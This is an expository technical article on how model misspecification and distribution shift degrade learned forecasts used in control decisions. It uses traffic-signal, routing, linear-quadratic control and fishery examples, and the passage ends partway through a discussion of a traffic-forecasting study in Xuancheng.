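# Misspecification and distribution shift in learned forecasting models used for control decisions

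## How a forecast becomes a control decision

A learned forecasting model is a statistical model fitted to past records that estimates a future quantity, such as the number of cars that will reach a junction in the next minute, the electricity a city will use tomorrow afternoon, or the position of a robot arm a tenth of a second from now. The forecast may be a single number, a range or a full probability distribution. In automatic control, it usually goes straight to a controller, which is a rule, optimiser or learned policy that uses the forecast and the current state to choose an action, such as changing a traffic light, starting a generator or moving the arm. The controller repeats this seconds or hours later, in conditions that its last action helped to produce.

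Traffic signals show on a small scale how a forecast becomes a control decision. Most urban signals still run fixed timing plans, which engineers revise only every three to five years, according to Jiang, Qian and colleagues in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026). The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) describes adaptive systems that forecast traffic a few seconds ahead and adjust the lights accordingly. For a ten-second forecast, these systems need a sensor ten seconds' drive from the stop line, which is about 76 metres at 7.6 metres per second. The learned model in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) forecasts further ahead, predicting queues up to 60 seconds in advance at 21 junctions in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany.

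### One decision at one junction

Suppose a main road crosses a side road, with one lane on each. A lane discharges 0.5 cars per second of green, a green lasts at least 30 seconds, and each switch wastes five seconds. These settings come from *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (Long, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of nine junctions in Xuancheng, China. The queues and arrivals in this example are invented.

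Sensors count 4 cars waiting on the main road, which has the green, and 10 on the side road. From recent counts and the time of day, the model forecasts 10 arrivals on the main road and 2 on the side road in each of the next two half-minutes. The controller must now decide who gets the green. For each road it can work out the next queue from

$$q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; q_t + a_t - s_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the number of cars waiting, $a_t$ the arrivals and $s_t$ the number of cars the light could let through. Thirty seconds of unbroken green let through 15 cars. After a switch only 25 seconds remain, enough for 12. A red light lets through none. The optimiser tries all four plans for the next minute and adds up the cars still waiting at 30 and at 60 seconds.

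| Green for the first 30 s, then the next 30 s | Cars waiting, by the forecast | Cars waiting, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Main, main | 12 + 14 = 26 | 12 + 14 = 26 |
| Main, side | 12 + 12 = 24 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| Side, main | 14 + 14 = 28 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Side, side | 14 + 24 = 38 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

The plan "main, side" scores best under the forecast, so the controller keeps the main road green. But a crash upstream has cut the flow, and one car instead of ten arrives each half-minute. The main-road queue clears in ten seconds, and the light then stays green for almost no traffic while the side-road queue grows to 12 cars.

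The next decision starts from those 12 cars. The count is also logged, in a row that holds the queues before the action, the action, and the queues after it. Engineers use that row as training data when they next refit the model. It records what happened when the main road stayed green, but no row records what a switch would have done, because no switch took place.

Every such log therefore reflects an earlier controller, the rule or people that chose the actions while the sensors were recording. Nguyen and colleagues used MaxPressure, a standard rule that favours movements with long queues behind the stop line and room on the road ahead. In a third of the Ingolstadt training episodes, they also mixed in random green phases so that the training data would include decisions MaxPressure rarely makes.

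### Rain, and the effect of a green light

The controller in this example relied on two kinds of prediction. The first, whether it will rain at six o'clock, applies to every plan the optimiser might consider, because the lights do not affect the rain. The second, the queue at the end of a green, depends on the lights, so the controller needs a model that takes the action as an input and predicts the queue separately for each candidate green.

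Signal control affects some arrivals but not others. At the edge of a network, arrivals come from outside, so *Adaptive model predictive control for traffic signal timing with unknown demand* (2025) treats this demand as a separate input from the discharge rates and turning shares that govern how queues respond. In the middle of a network, one junction's arrivals are another junction's departures. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give their model the candidate phases at both the junction and its upstream neighbours. They contrast this with traffic forecasters that extrapolate from past measurements alone. Such a forecaster predicts the same queue for every signal plan, so an optimiser cannot use it to choose between plans, however well it scores on accuracy.

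An ordinary forecast estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the outcome among cases where $x$ happened to occur, but a controller needs $p(y \mid do(x))$, the outcome if it makes $x$ occur. *Everything Is Prediction*, a paper on machine learning as Bayesian inference, points out that even a perfectly accurate forecast can't supply the second without further causal assumptions. Similarly, *From algorithms to action* observes that a model of patients' outcomes assumes doctors will keep treating people as they always have. At a road junction, side-road queues might be short on Fridays because engineers gave the side road a long green that day. If a controller treats the short queues as a sign of low demand and cuts the green, the queues will soon grow.

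### Plan, act once, look again

The procedure at the junction is a small case of model predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s. Gros (2025), in *AI for Operational Decisions*, writes it as an optimisation that the controller solves afresh at every step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} L(x_k,u_k) + T(x_N)\right], \qquad x_{k+1} \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid x_k,u_k)$$

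Here $x_k$ is the state (the queues), $u_k$ the action (the green), $L$ the cost of one step and $T$ the terminal cost, which depends on the state at the end of the plan. The learned model $\hat p$ gives the next state for each state and action. The search starts from the state the sensors have just measured and plans ahead over the horizon $N$. The controller carries out only the first action, $u_0$, then measures again and discards the rest of the plan.

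Nguyen and colleagues' traffic signal controller makes a decision every 10 seconds. In Ingolstadt, it chooses phases for the next 30 seconds and forecasts traffic 60 seconds ahead, holding the last phase for the remaining 30. They wanted the forecast to be long enough for the effect of a green light to reach the neighbouring junction. A shorter forecast could miss the congestion that a plan causes there. However, the model forecasts one 10-second step at a time, so the sixth step relies on five earlier forecasts and no new measurement.

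Replanning corrects some errors. If the queue turns out longer than predicted, the next plan starts from the measured queue rather than the predicted one. But replanning doesn't correct the model, which will make the same error about the next green phase. Careful optimisation doesn't correct the model either. The planner in the Ingolstadt work accepts a change of plan only if it lowers the predicted cost, so the final plan never has a higher predicted cost than the initial one. Nguyen and colleagues state that this guarantee does not extend to actual traffic.

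Experiments can partly measure how much the model matters in this procedure. Nguyen and colleagues kept the sensors, planner and objective fixed and replaced their learned model with two versions of a calibrated store-and-forward model, a standard set of equations for queues. Travel time rose by 31 to 34%. They fitted both kinds of model to data from the same simulator they used for testing, so the size of the gap on a real street is unknown.

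### Two ways of keeping score

An engineer can test a forecast in open loop by running the model over recorded data and comparing each forecast with what happened. In this test, the crash gives an error of nine cars per half-minute on the main road, and the model's output has no effect on the next row of the record. In closed loop, the controller acts on the forecast, its actions change the queue, and the model makes its next forecast from that changed queue. Long and colleagues test their forecasts both ways, first against seven days of data held out of training and then by using them to control the signals in simulation.

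For the decision itself the natural score is regret: the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the best action available. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), a tutorial on training models for the decisions they feed, defines it case by case. In general notation,

$$\text{regret} = C(u(\hat y),\, y) - C(u(y),\, y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast, $y$ the outcome, $u(\cdot)$ the best action for a given forecast and $C$ the cost. Both terms use the true outcome. At the junction the chosen plan left 15 waiting cars over the two counts and the best plan would have left 7, so the regret is 8. If nine cars had arrived in each half-minute instead of ten, the forecast would still have been wrong, but "main, side" would still have been the best plan and the regret would have been zero.

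### Three sources of error

A forecast can be wrong simply because there is too little data. If the log has only three Friday evenings of heavy rain, the estimate for such an evening is based on those three. Another winter of records will improve the estimate.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true process, so more data of the same kind does not remove the error. Suppose a model makes the number of cars leaving a traffic light proportional to the seconds of green. This is correct while there is a queue. But a queue of ten cars clears in 20 seconds, and after that only new arrivals pass, so no single slope fits both periods.

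Some theorists regard misspecification as a fading concern. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) assumes a well-specified model, partly on the grounds that modern models are large enough to contain almost any true distribution. Gros is less hopeful about control, because rich models need huge amounts of data and are slow to simulate, so practitioners simplify and accept the bias. Gros's view seems more accurate for traffic signals. A larger model also can't make up for what the sensors miss. Even a network with a billion parameters cannot reproduce a process that depends on cars queuing out of sensor range if it receives only stop-line counts.

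The remaining source is distribution shift, where the data the model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. For example, a model may forecast last year's traffic very well but this year's poorly. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so either factor can change.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in $p(x)$: the inputs change in frequency while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Before Christmas, long evening queues become common, but a queue of 15 still takes 30 seconds to clear.
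- **Conditional shift** is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the relation itself. Roadworks narrow the exit, and 30 seconds of green now clear 8 cars instead of 15.

Covariate shift is visible in the inputs as they arrive, but conditional shift can go unnoticed until the outcomes arrive because the inputs may look ordinary. Covariate shift does the most damage when the model is also misspecified. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that a correctly specified model can still learn the right relation from the old inputs, given enough data, whereas a misspecified model's best fit to the old inputs may be a poor fit for the new ones.

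The cause of a shift matters as much as its kind, because the remedy depends on the cause. Often the cause is a change in the outside world, such as the crash on the main road. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial data streams, separates abrupt changes from gradual and incremental ones, and notes that old conditions may return, as school terms do.

The controller's own actions are another cause of distribution shift. If the earlier controller never let the side-road queue pass 12 cars and a new one lets it reach 20, the new controller will keep producing queues longer than any in the model's training data. Retraining is an awkward fix because the refitted model changes the controller's choices, which change the data again.

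People can also respond to the forecast, or to the decision it led to. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a service that predicts light traffic on a route. Drivers switch to that route, and the traffic is no longer light. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called performative. Jiang and colleagues model a slower response, in which new signal timings change which routes people take and whether they drive at all.

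### Where each failure enters

Another hazard can arise even with ample data and unchanged conditions. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once it is optimised. Queue length within sensor range is one such measure. In the Ingolstadt network, 154 of the 158 signal-controlled lanes are shorter than the 200-metre detection range, and each lane's measurement excludes cars upstream of the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a controller can reduce the measured queues by holding cars further back, where they are not counted. They added upstream measurements for this reason, but queues beyond those are still not measured.

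On the loop from sensor to signal and back, the failures enter at different points:

| Step | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|
| Sensors count the queues | Cars wait out of range, and the controller optimises a partial measure |
| Engineers fit the model to the log | The log is thin, the model is misspecified, or the earlier controller never tried the relevant actions |
| The model forecasts | The outside world has changed since training |
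| The optimiser compares plans | Model exploitation: a plan wins because the model is wrong about it |
| The light changes and the queues move | An error in one decision becomes the starting state of the next |
| Drivers respond | Routes and trips change, and the quantity being forecast changes with them |
| The log gains new rows | The next model learns from conditions that this controller produced |

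## What a model learns when its form is wrong

Nothing visibly goes wrong when an engineer fits a misspecified model. The software returns parameter values, and as data accumulate, these converge to the values that give the best approximation the model's form allows, on average over the training inputs.

### Convergence to the best wrong model

Engineers fit many forecasting models by maximum likelihood: they choose the parameters $\theta$ under which the recorded outcomes would have been most probable. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows in a few lines where this leads when no $\theta$ is right. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the true distribution of outcomes and $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the model's. As the number of records $n$ grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value, which splits into two terms:

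$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/f_\theta)$ under the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Only the second term contains $\theta$, so the estimate converges to

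$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Halbert White set out the conditions for this convergence in "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982). If the model has the right form, $\theta^*$ is the true parameter.

The formula becomes more familiar for a model that predicts a mean $m_\theta(x)$ with normal errors of fixed spread. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is proportional to the squared gap between their means, so maximum likelihood becomes least squares:

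$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\big(\mu(x) - m_\theta(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the true mean outcome. The training distribution enters as a weight. An error at an input that makes up 1% of the log counts for a hundredth of what the same error would count for if it occurred everywhere.

Standard errors don't reveal that the model's form is wrong. The usual formula assumes the form is right. The sandwich estimator corrects for misspecification, but even the corrected standard error measures only how far the estimate is likely to be from $\theta^*$. With enough data it shrinks towards zero, however poorly $\theta^*$ describes the road.

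### A straight line through a travel-time curve

Suppose the true travel time on a road is $10(1 + 0.15r^4)$ minutes, where $r$ is the ratio of flow to capacity. Transport planners commonly use curves of this shape. Travel time stays at about ten minutes until flow nears capacity, then climbs steeply.

A routing service fits a straight line to its log of trips. Half the trips took place at $r = 0.3$ and half at $r = 0.8$, so with enough trips the least-squares line meets the curve at those two points. Between them, the line is off by at most 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds, which is too little for a dispatcher to notice.

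One evening $r$ reaches 1.2. The line predicts 11.1 minutes, and the service sends a driver down this road instead of an alternative that takes 12 minutes. The trip takes 13.1 minutes, so the regret is 1.1 minutes. Fitting the line to a million more trips at the old flows would not change the prediction.

| Flow to capacity, $r$ | True time | Line fitted at 0.3 and 0.8 | Line fitted at 0.8 and 1.2 | Line with the smallest worst error from 0.3 to 1.2 |
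|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.55 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| 1.2 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

A service with a busier log, with half its entries at $r = 0.8$ and half at $r = 1.2$, would predict the evening correctly but give an impossible 7.5 minutes at night. Its slope would be 6.2 minutes per unit of $r$, compared with 1.2 for the first service on the same road. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes this as a reason studies with the same variables and the same model can report conflicting coefficients. Its sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), states that the least-squares slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is nonlinear.

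The narrow range of the first log also hid the fault, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. With one input, an engineer could plot the data and perhaps see the bend. According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), detecting such a bend gets harder with each added input and becomes nearly impossible when inputs outnumber records.

### What the right form buys

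Suppose the service instead fits the correct form, $a + br^4$, to the same log. Two well-measured points are enough to determine $a = 10$ and $b = 1.5$, and the model then predicts 13.1 minutes at $r = 1.2$, a flow absent from the log. The covariate shift that made the straight-line model fail does no lasting harm here.

It does make the data less informative. Suppose single trips scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of one minute. After 100 trips, the standard error of the prediction at $r = 1.2$ is 0.93 minutes, which is too large to distinguish 13.1 minutes reliably from 12. After 10,000 trips it falls to 0.09 minutes, but the straight line's error of 2.0 minutes does not shrink with more trips.

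*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* proves the general version. With a well-specified model, the excess error under the new inputs is of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the old and new inputs, which measure how sharply data from each would pin down the parameters. No method can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. In the travel-time example the trace is about 87, and without any shift it would be 2, the number of parameters. So the service needs roughly 44 times as many trips for the same accuracy, but it can get there.

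This requires knowing the form. Curves with $r^2$ or $r^6$ in place of $r^4$, drawn through the same two points, stay within seven seconds of the truth between those points, but at $r = 1.2$ they predict 11.5 and 16.9 minutes respectively. A large neural network can represent all three curves, so it counts as well specified, but a log that stops at $r = 0.8$ provides very little basis for choosing among them. The theorem covers models whose parameters can be identified from the old data, and a flexible network trained on a narrow range may not meet that condition.

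The classical remedy for a misspecified model is to weight the records. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with ample data, the best weight for each record is the density of its input in the new conditions divided by its density in the old. If half of the evening's trips will be at $r = 1.2$ but only one record in a hundred is, each of those records gets a weight of 50. The fit then moves towards the line that best fits the evening's trips, but it depends heavily on a few records. Weighting cannot account for the trips at $r = 1.2$ if the log has no records there.

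### Misspecification amplification

Weighting also requires knowing the new inputs in advance, and a controller often doesn't. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, ask how bad ordinary least squares can get in that case. They describe the problem with two numbers. The first, $\varepsilon_\infty$, is the largest error, at any input, of the best model in the family. The second, $C_\infty$, is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common after the shift. Even with unlimited data, the squared error of least squares under the new inputs can reach

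$$C_\infty\,\varepsilon_\infty^2$$

although the family contains a model whose squared error never exceeds $\varepsilon_\infty^2$. They call this misspecification amplification.

The construction needs only two candidate models. Suppose model A is wrong by one minute on every input. Model B is exactly right on 96% of the training inputs and wrong by just under five minutes on the other 4%, where the road is close to capacity. A's mean squared error in training is 1, and B's is just under $0.04 \times 25 = 1$, so least squares selects B. If an incident then brings the road close to capacity for every trip, those inputs become 25 times as common. B's mean squared error rises to almost 25, while A's is still 1.

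Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares models only where their predictions differ substantially:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)| \ge \tau\}\left[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\right]$$

The method compares each candidate $f$ with every other candidate $g$ on the records where they disagree by at least $\tau$, and keeps the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. If $\tau$ is three minutes in the example, the method ignores the 96% of records where A and B differ by only one minute, so B's advantage there no longer counts. A does much better on the remaining 4%.

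With $\tau = 3\varepsilon_\infty$, the squared error under the new inputs is at most $17\varepsilon_\infty^2$ plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate, so $C_\infty$ no longer multiplies the part of the error that remains. This guarantee improves on the worst case for least squares only when $C_\infty$ exceeds 17, so it does not help with small shifts. The larger obstacle is computation. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be tractable, since the cut-off at $\tau$ makes the objective neither smooth nor convex. For now, the method shows that amplification is a property of least squares and can be avoided even when the model is misspecified.

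That conclusion depends on the family containing a model that is nearly right everywhere. The family of straight lines contains such a model, shown in the last column of the table, which errs by at most 0.56 minutes from 0.3 to 1.2 and would have led to the correct choice, the 12-minute alternative. But disagreement-based regression could not have found that line from the first service's log either, because the log has no trips at 1.2, which makes the factor $C_\infty$ infinite. Amortila and colleagues also show that if a family is close to the truth only on average over the training inputs, no method that picks a member of the family can avoid amplification.

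The same effect also occurs when policies are learned from a log. Here, $C$ is how much more often some combination of state and action would occur under a candidate policy than in the log. Under a standard learning method, the loss from misspecification grows with $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{C}$. Disagreement-based regression removes the $\sqrt{C}$ factor.

### Treating the estimated model as true

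A routing error delays one driver by a minute. A wrong model used in closed loop can do much more harm than that, or much less. The simplest approach is certainty-equivalent control, which fits a model and then computes the best controller as if the model were exactly right.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analyse this for the standard textbook problem, in which the state follows

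$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

with random noise $w_t$, and the cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the action. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the error in the estimates of $A$ and $B$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the controller's average cost $\hat J$ exceeds the optimal cost $J_*$ by at most

$$\hat J - J_* \le K\varepsilon^2$$

where the constant $K$ depends on the system. The square comes from two facts. A small error in the model produces a proportionally small error in the controller's gain, which sets how strongly it responds to the state. And cost is flat around the best gain, as any smooth function is at its minimum, so a small error in the gain costs only its square.

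A one-dimensional traffic queue shows how much an error in a model's coefficient degrades control. Let $x$ be the number of cars above a target and $u$ the extra green time, in units that each clear one car, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t - bu_t + w_t$ with $b = 1$ and noise $w_t$ of variance 1. The goal is to minimize the average of $x^2 + u^2$. The best rule is $u = 0.618x$, which gives an average of 1.618. An engineer who overestimates $b$ by 10% will choose a gain of 0.591, which raises the average 0.14% above the minimum. Overestimating by 20% raises it 0.54%, about four times as much for twice the error.

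The estimation error $\varepsilon$ typically falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples, so the excess loss, which scales as $\varepsilon^2$, falls as $1/N$. This holds only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If the engineer's model has $b = 1$ but each unit of green actually clears more than 3.24 cars, every correction overshoots by more than the original error and the swings grow without limit. Mania and colleagues note that a robust controller, designed to allow for model error, tolerates larger errors, but the bound on its excess loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

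In this analysis the true system is linear, so enough data can drive $\varepsilon$ to zero. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, remove that comfort. Their controller builds its estimate of $A$ and $B$ from a fixed set of component matrices, learned beforehand from related systems, and no combination of the components equals the truth. Over $T$ steps, its expected cumulative regret is at most

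$$c_0 \log^2 T + c_1\sqrt{d_\theta d_u}\,\sqrt{T}\log T + c_2\sqrt{d}\;T$$

where $d_\theta$ is the number of parameters to fit, $d_u$ the number of control inputs and $d$ a measure of the misspecification. The first two terms come from learning, and per step they fade. The last is a fixed toll on every step, which more data does not reduce.

Lee and colleagues still defend the misspecified model for short runs because it has fewer parameters to learn, so it can outperform a model learned from scratch until the effects of misspecification accumulate. This argument seems right for a controller that must adapt within minutes, but weak for one that will run unchanged for years. Their guarantee also assumes that the misspecification is small and that a stabilising controller is available from the start. The algorithm permanently reverts to that controller if the state or the gain grows too large.

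### When a small error destabilises the loop

An older paper, Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), seems to contradict all this. It considers the same kind of linear-quadratic problem, except that the controller can't measure the whole state and estimates it from noisy readings with a Kalman filter, which relies on the model. When the controller measures the full state, the optimal design in continuous time has a guaranteed safety margin, and stays stable even if the actuator has only a little over half its modelled strength. Doyle showed that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is in the loop.

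The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. Let $q$ be the weight on the state in the cost and $\sigma$ the intensity of the noise driving the system, and define $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the actuator is really $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

An actuator 5.6% too strong is enough to destabilise the loop when $q = \sigma = 1$, and one 0.01% too strong is enough when both are 10,000. Doyle pointed out that engineers often raised these two settings because they believed it would make a design less sensitive.

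In Doyle's example the model has the right form and one wrong number. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied a model with a missing part. Their subject was adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. The designer assumes a system that responds to its input with a simple one-second lag. The real system is

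$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

in the notation of control engineering, where $s$ stands for differentiation in time. The second factor is a fast, well-damped response that the model leaves out. For an input that oscillates at 1 radian per second, about once every six seconds, leaving it out changes the predicted amplitude by 0.4%. At 16.1 radians per second, the missing factor halves the amplitude and adds a delay of about a quarter of a cycle.

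The designer's model places no upper limit on the feedback gain, but the standard stability test puts the real system's limit at about 17. Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations at a gain of 0.65, far below that limit, and asked the system to hold a constant output while a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ corrupted the measurement. The output appeared to settle, but the gain drifted steadily until the loop became unstable. The drift occurred because the adaptation rule changes the gain in proportion to the measured output multiplied by the tracking error. The disturbance appears in both, and the product of two matching oscillations has a non-zero average. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability, and the delay varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output.

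The drift resembles the routing service's problem that evening. The simple model is accurate for slow signals, but a rising gain moves the loop towards fast signals, for which the model is wrong. The model would have scored very well in a test on records of slow, calm operation.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. They chose some of their inputs to cause failure within a reasonable simulation time, but persistent small disturbances are common in real machinery, and their objection persisted. According to *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later MIT thesis, practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems long remained an open problem. The thesis offers a solution for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

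### Which assumptions separate the results

Doyle's result is consistent with Mania and colleagues' theorem. The theorem, which also covers Kalman-filter controllers, guarantees that for each system there is some error small enough to be harmless. Doyle showed that no single error is small enough for every system. As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, the largest harmless error shrinks towards zero, and the theorem's threshold has to shrink with it. An engineer who knows only that a model is accurate to within 1% therefore can't conclude that the loop is safe. Safety depends on the system, so in practice the margin of the particular design has to be tested.

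The results of Mania and colleagues don't conflict with those of Rohrs and colleagues, because they apply under different conditions. Mania and colleagues assume that the model has the right number of state variables, so that its only errors are in the entries of $A$ and $B$. A model that leaves out one of the system's responses has no entries for it, so this assumption doesn't cover the omission. Their main result also assumes that the gain stays fixed once computed and that the noise is independent from one step to the next. In the simulation that drifted, the gain kept changing and the disturbance followed a repeating pattern.

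For nonlinear systems, the size of a model's error depends on how it is measured. In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2020) study whether the cost of a policy that is optimal for a wrong model approaches the optimal cost as the model approaches the truth. They show that it does, under mild conditions, when closeness is measured by total variation. But total variation is too strict for many models. If the next state is certain and the model misses it by a millimetre, the distance is already at its maximum. Models learned from data typically approach the truth only in a weaker sense, for which Kara and Yüksel need further restrictions on the system and its sensors. They give counterexamples without these restrictions, in which the model converges to the truth but the cost of the policy built on it does not converge to the optimum.

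## Why a more accurate forecast need not give a better decision

When travel-time forecasts are scored by average error, a one-minute mistake counts the same on every trip. But a driver loses time only when the mistake changes the route, and the loss depends on how much slower the chosen road is than the best one. So one forecast can have a lower average error than another and still lead to worse decisions, even when there are only two options.

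### Two roads and two forecasts

In a simpler version of the earlier example, the routing service's driver can take the main road or an alternative that always takes 12 minutes. The main road takes 10 minutes on eight evenings out of ten and 13 minutes on the other two.

| | Quiet evening (8 in 10) | Busy evening (2 in 10) | Mean absolute error | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time on the main road | 10 | 13 | | |
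| Forecast A | 10 | 11.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Forecast B | 11 | 15 | 1.2 | 0 |

With forecast A, the service sends the driver down the main road every evening, which wastes a minute whenever the road is busy. Forecast B gets the travel time wrong every evening, and its mean error is four times as large as A's, but it always correctly predicts whether the main road will take more or less than 12 minutes.

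For any choice between two options, let $\Delta$ be the true difference in cost and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted difference. Then

$$\text{regret} = \begin{cases} |\Delta| & \text{if } \hat\Delta \text{ and } \Delta \text{ have opposite signs} \\ 0 & \text{if they have the same sign} \end{cases}$$

The signs can differ only if the error in the predicted difference is larger than $|\Delta|$. Regret therefore never exceeds that error, so a nearly perfect forecast leads to little regret. But when two forecasts are both imperfect, the one with the lower average error can still lead to worse choices.

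This bound on regret also assumes that the service correctly computes the best route from the forecast. The bound does not apply to a controller that plans with a faulty model of its own, and even a perfect forecast may not improve its decisions.

### The forecast trap

When a decision repeats, accurate forecasts can also keep people from noticing the loss. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a fishery where striped bass and cormorants both eat three competing species of herring. The manager sets fixed levels of fishing for bass and herring, and gives the cormorants as much weight as the two harvests combined. The manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring.

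Boettiger gave this manager two simplified models that both lump the herring together. Model A has roughly the right food web and forecast both counted species accurately. Model B omits the feeding link between bass and herring, and its forecasts were far too high for bass and too low for cormorants. Yet the policy computed from model B achieved almost the maximum attainable utility, while the policy computed from model A achieved 38% of that maximum. Under model A's policy, the species declined steadily, as the model had predicted.

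A second simulation, with one species and a new catch limit each year, shows the cause more clearly. For each model, Boettiger computed the policy that would be best if the model were true. Model 2 forecast the stock far better than model 1, with and without fishing, but its policy left fewer fish and earned less money. Each year's count agreed with the forecast, so the manager had no reason to suspect that a better policy existed.

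Overfitting can't explain this, because Boettiger scored the forecasts only on new observations. The scoring rule guarantees that no forecast has a better expected score than the true process. The trap depends on every candidate model being misspecified. If the true model had been a candidate, it would have forecast at least as well as the other two and earned as much profit as the more profitable one.

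The growth curve, which gives the stock's yearly growth at each size, explains this result. When random variation is small and future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest. That policy depends on where the curve peaks, while the forecasts depend on its height. Model 2's curve was close to the true one but peaked at too small a stock size, whereas Model 1's peaked at the right size despite being far from the true curve.

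Suppose, as an invented example, that the true growth of a stock of $x$ tonnes is $0.8x(1-x/100)$ tonnes a year. Growth peaks at $x = 50$, where the manager can catch 20 tonnes every year.

| Model of yearly growth | Stock left after fishing | Forecast for next year | Count next year | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4x(1-x/100)$ | 50 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| $1.28x(1-x/40)$ | 20 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 12.8 |

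The first model underestimates growth by half at every stock size, and its forecast is 10 tonnes too low every year, but it leads to the best possible catch. The second predicts growth exactly at the one stock size the manager maintains, but it leads to only 64% of that catch. It is wrong at other stock sizes and implies that an unfished stock would level off at 40 tonnes, when the true figure is 100.

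The problem is non-uniqueness. Comparing forecasts with counts selects one of the infinitely many curves that give the right growth at 20 tonnes, but a good decision requires one of the infinitely many that peak at 50 tonnes.

Learning from new observations led to worse outcomes in Boettiger's simulations. A manager who began 99% sure of model 1 switched almost entirely to model 2 after a single update. Boettiger put the value of the new observations at −58% of the value of using model 1 alone, and at −32% when the manager could choose among 42 models. The comparison favors the manager who ignores the data, because that manager happened to start nearly certain of the better model. A manager who started with model 2 would have had much less to lose by learning.

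Boettiger suggests escaping the trap by considering a wider range of models and trying actions that none of them recommends. In the invented fishery, one year without fishing would be enough, because the second model predicts that a stock of 32.8 tonnes will grow by 7.6 tonnes, when it would actually grow by 17.6. A real fishery would lose a year's catch, and Boettiger warns that such experiments are not always worthwhile. The simulations show that the trap can occur, but not how common it is.

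### Better traffic forecasts in Xuancheng

In an October 2026 study, Long and colleagues tested whether better forecasts had value at nine junctions in Xuancheng. They reconstructed traffic demand from vehicle records for 29 days in April 2023 and kept the last seven days for the final test. Their models used the previous hour of traffic to forecast each of the next 15 minutes.

Compared with historical averages, the forecasts reduced mean absolute error by 4.03% for the traffic entering on each road, by 3.92% for separate movements (traffic from one entry road to a particular next road), and by 8.20% for movements in heavy demand.

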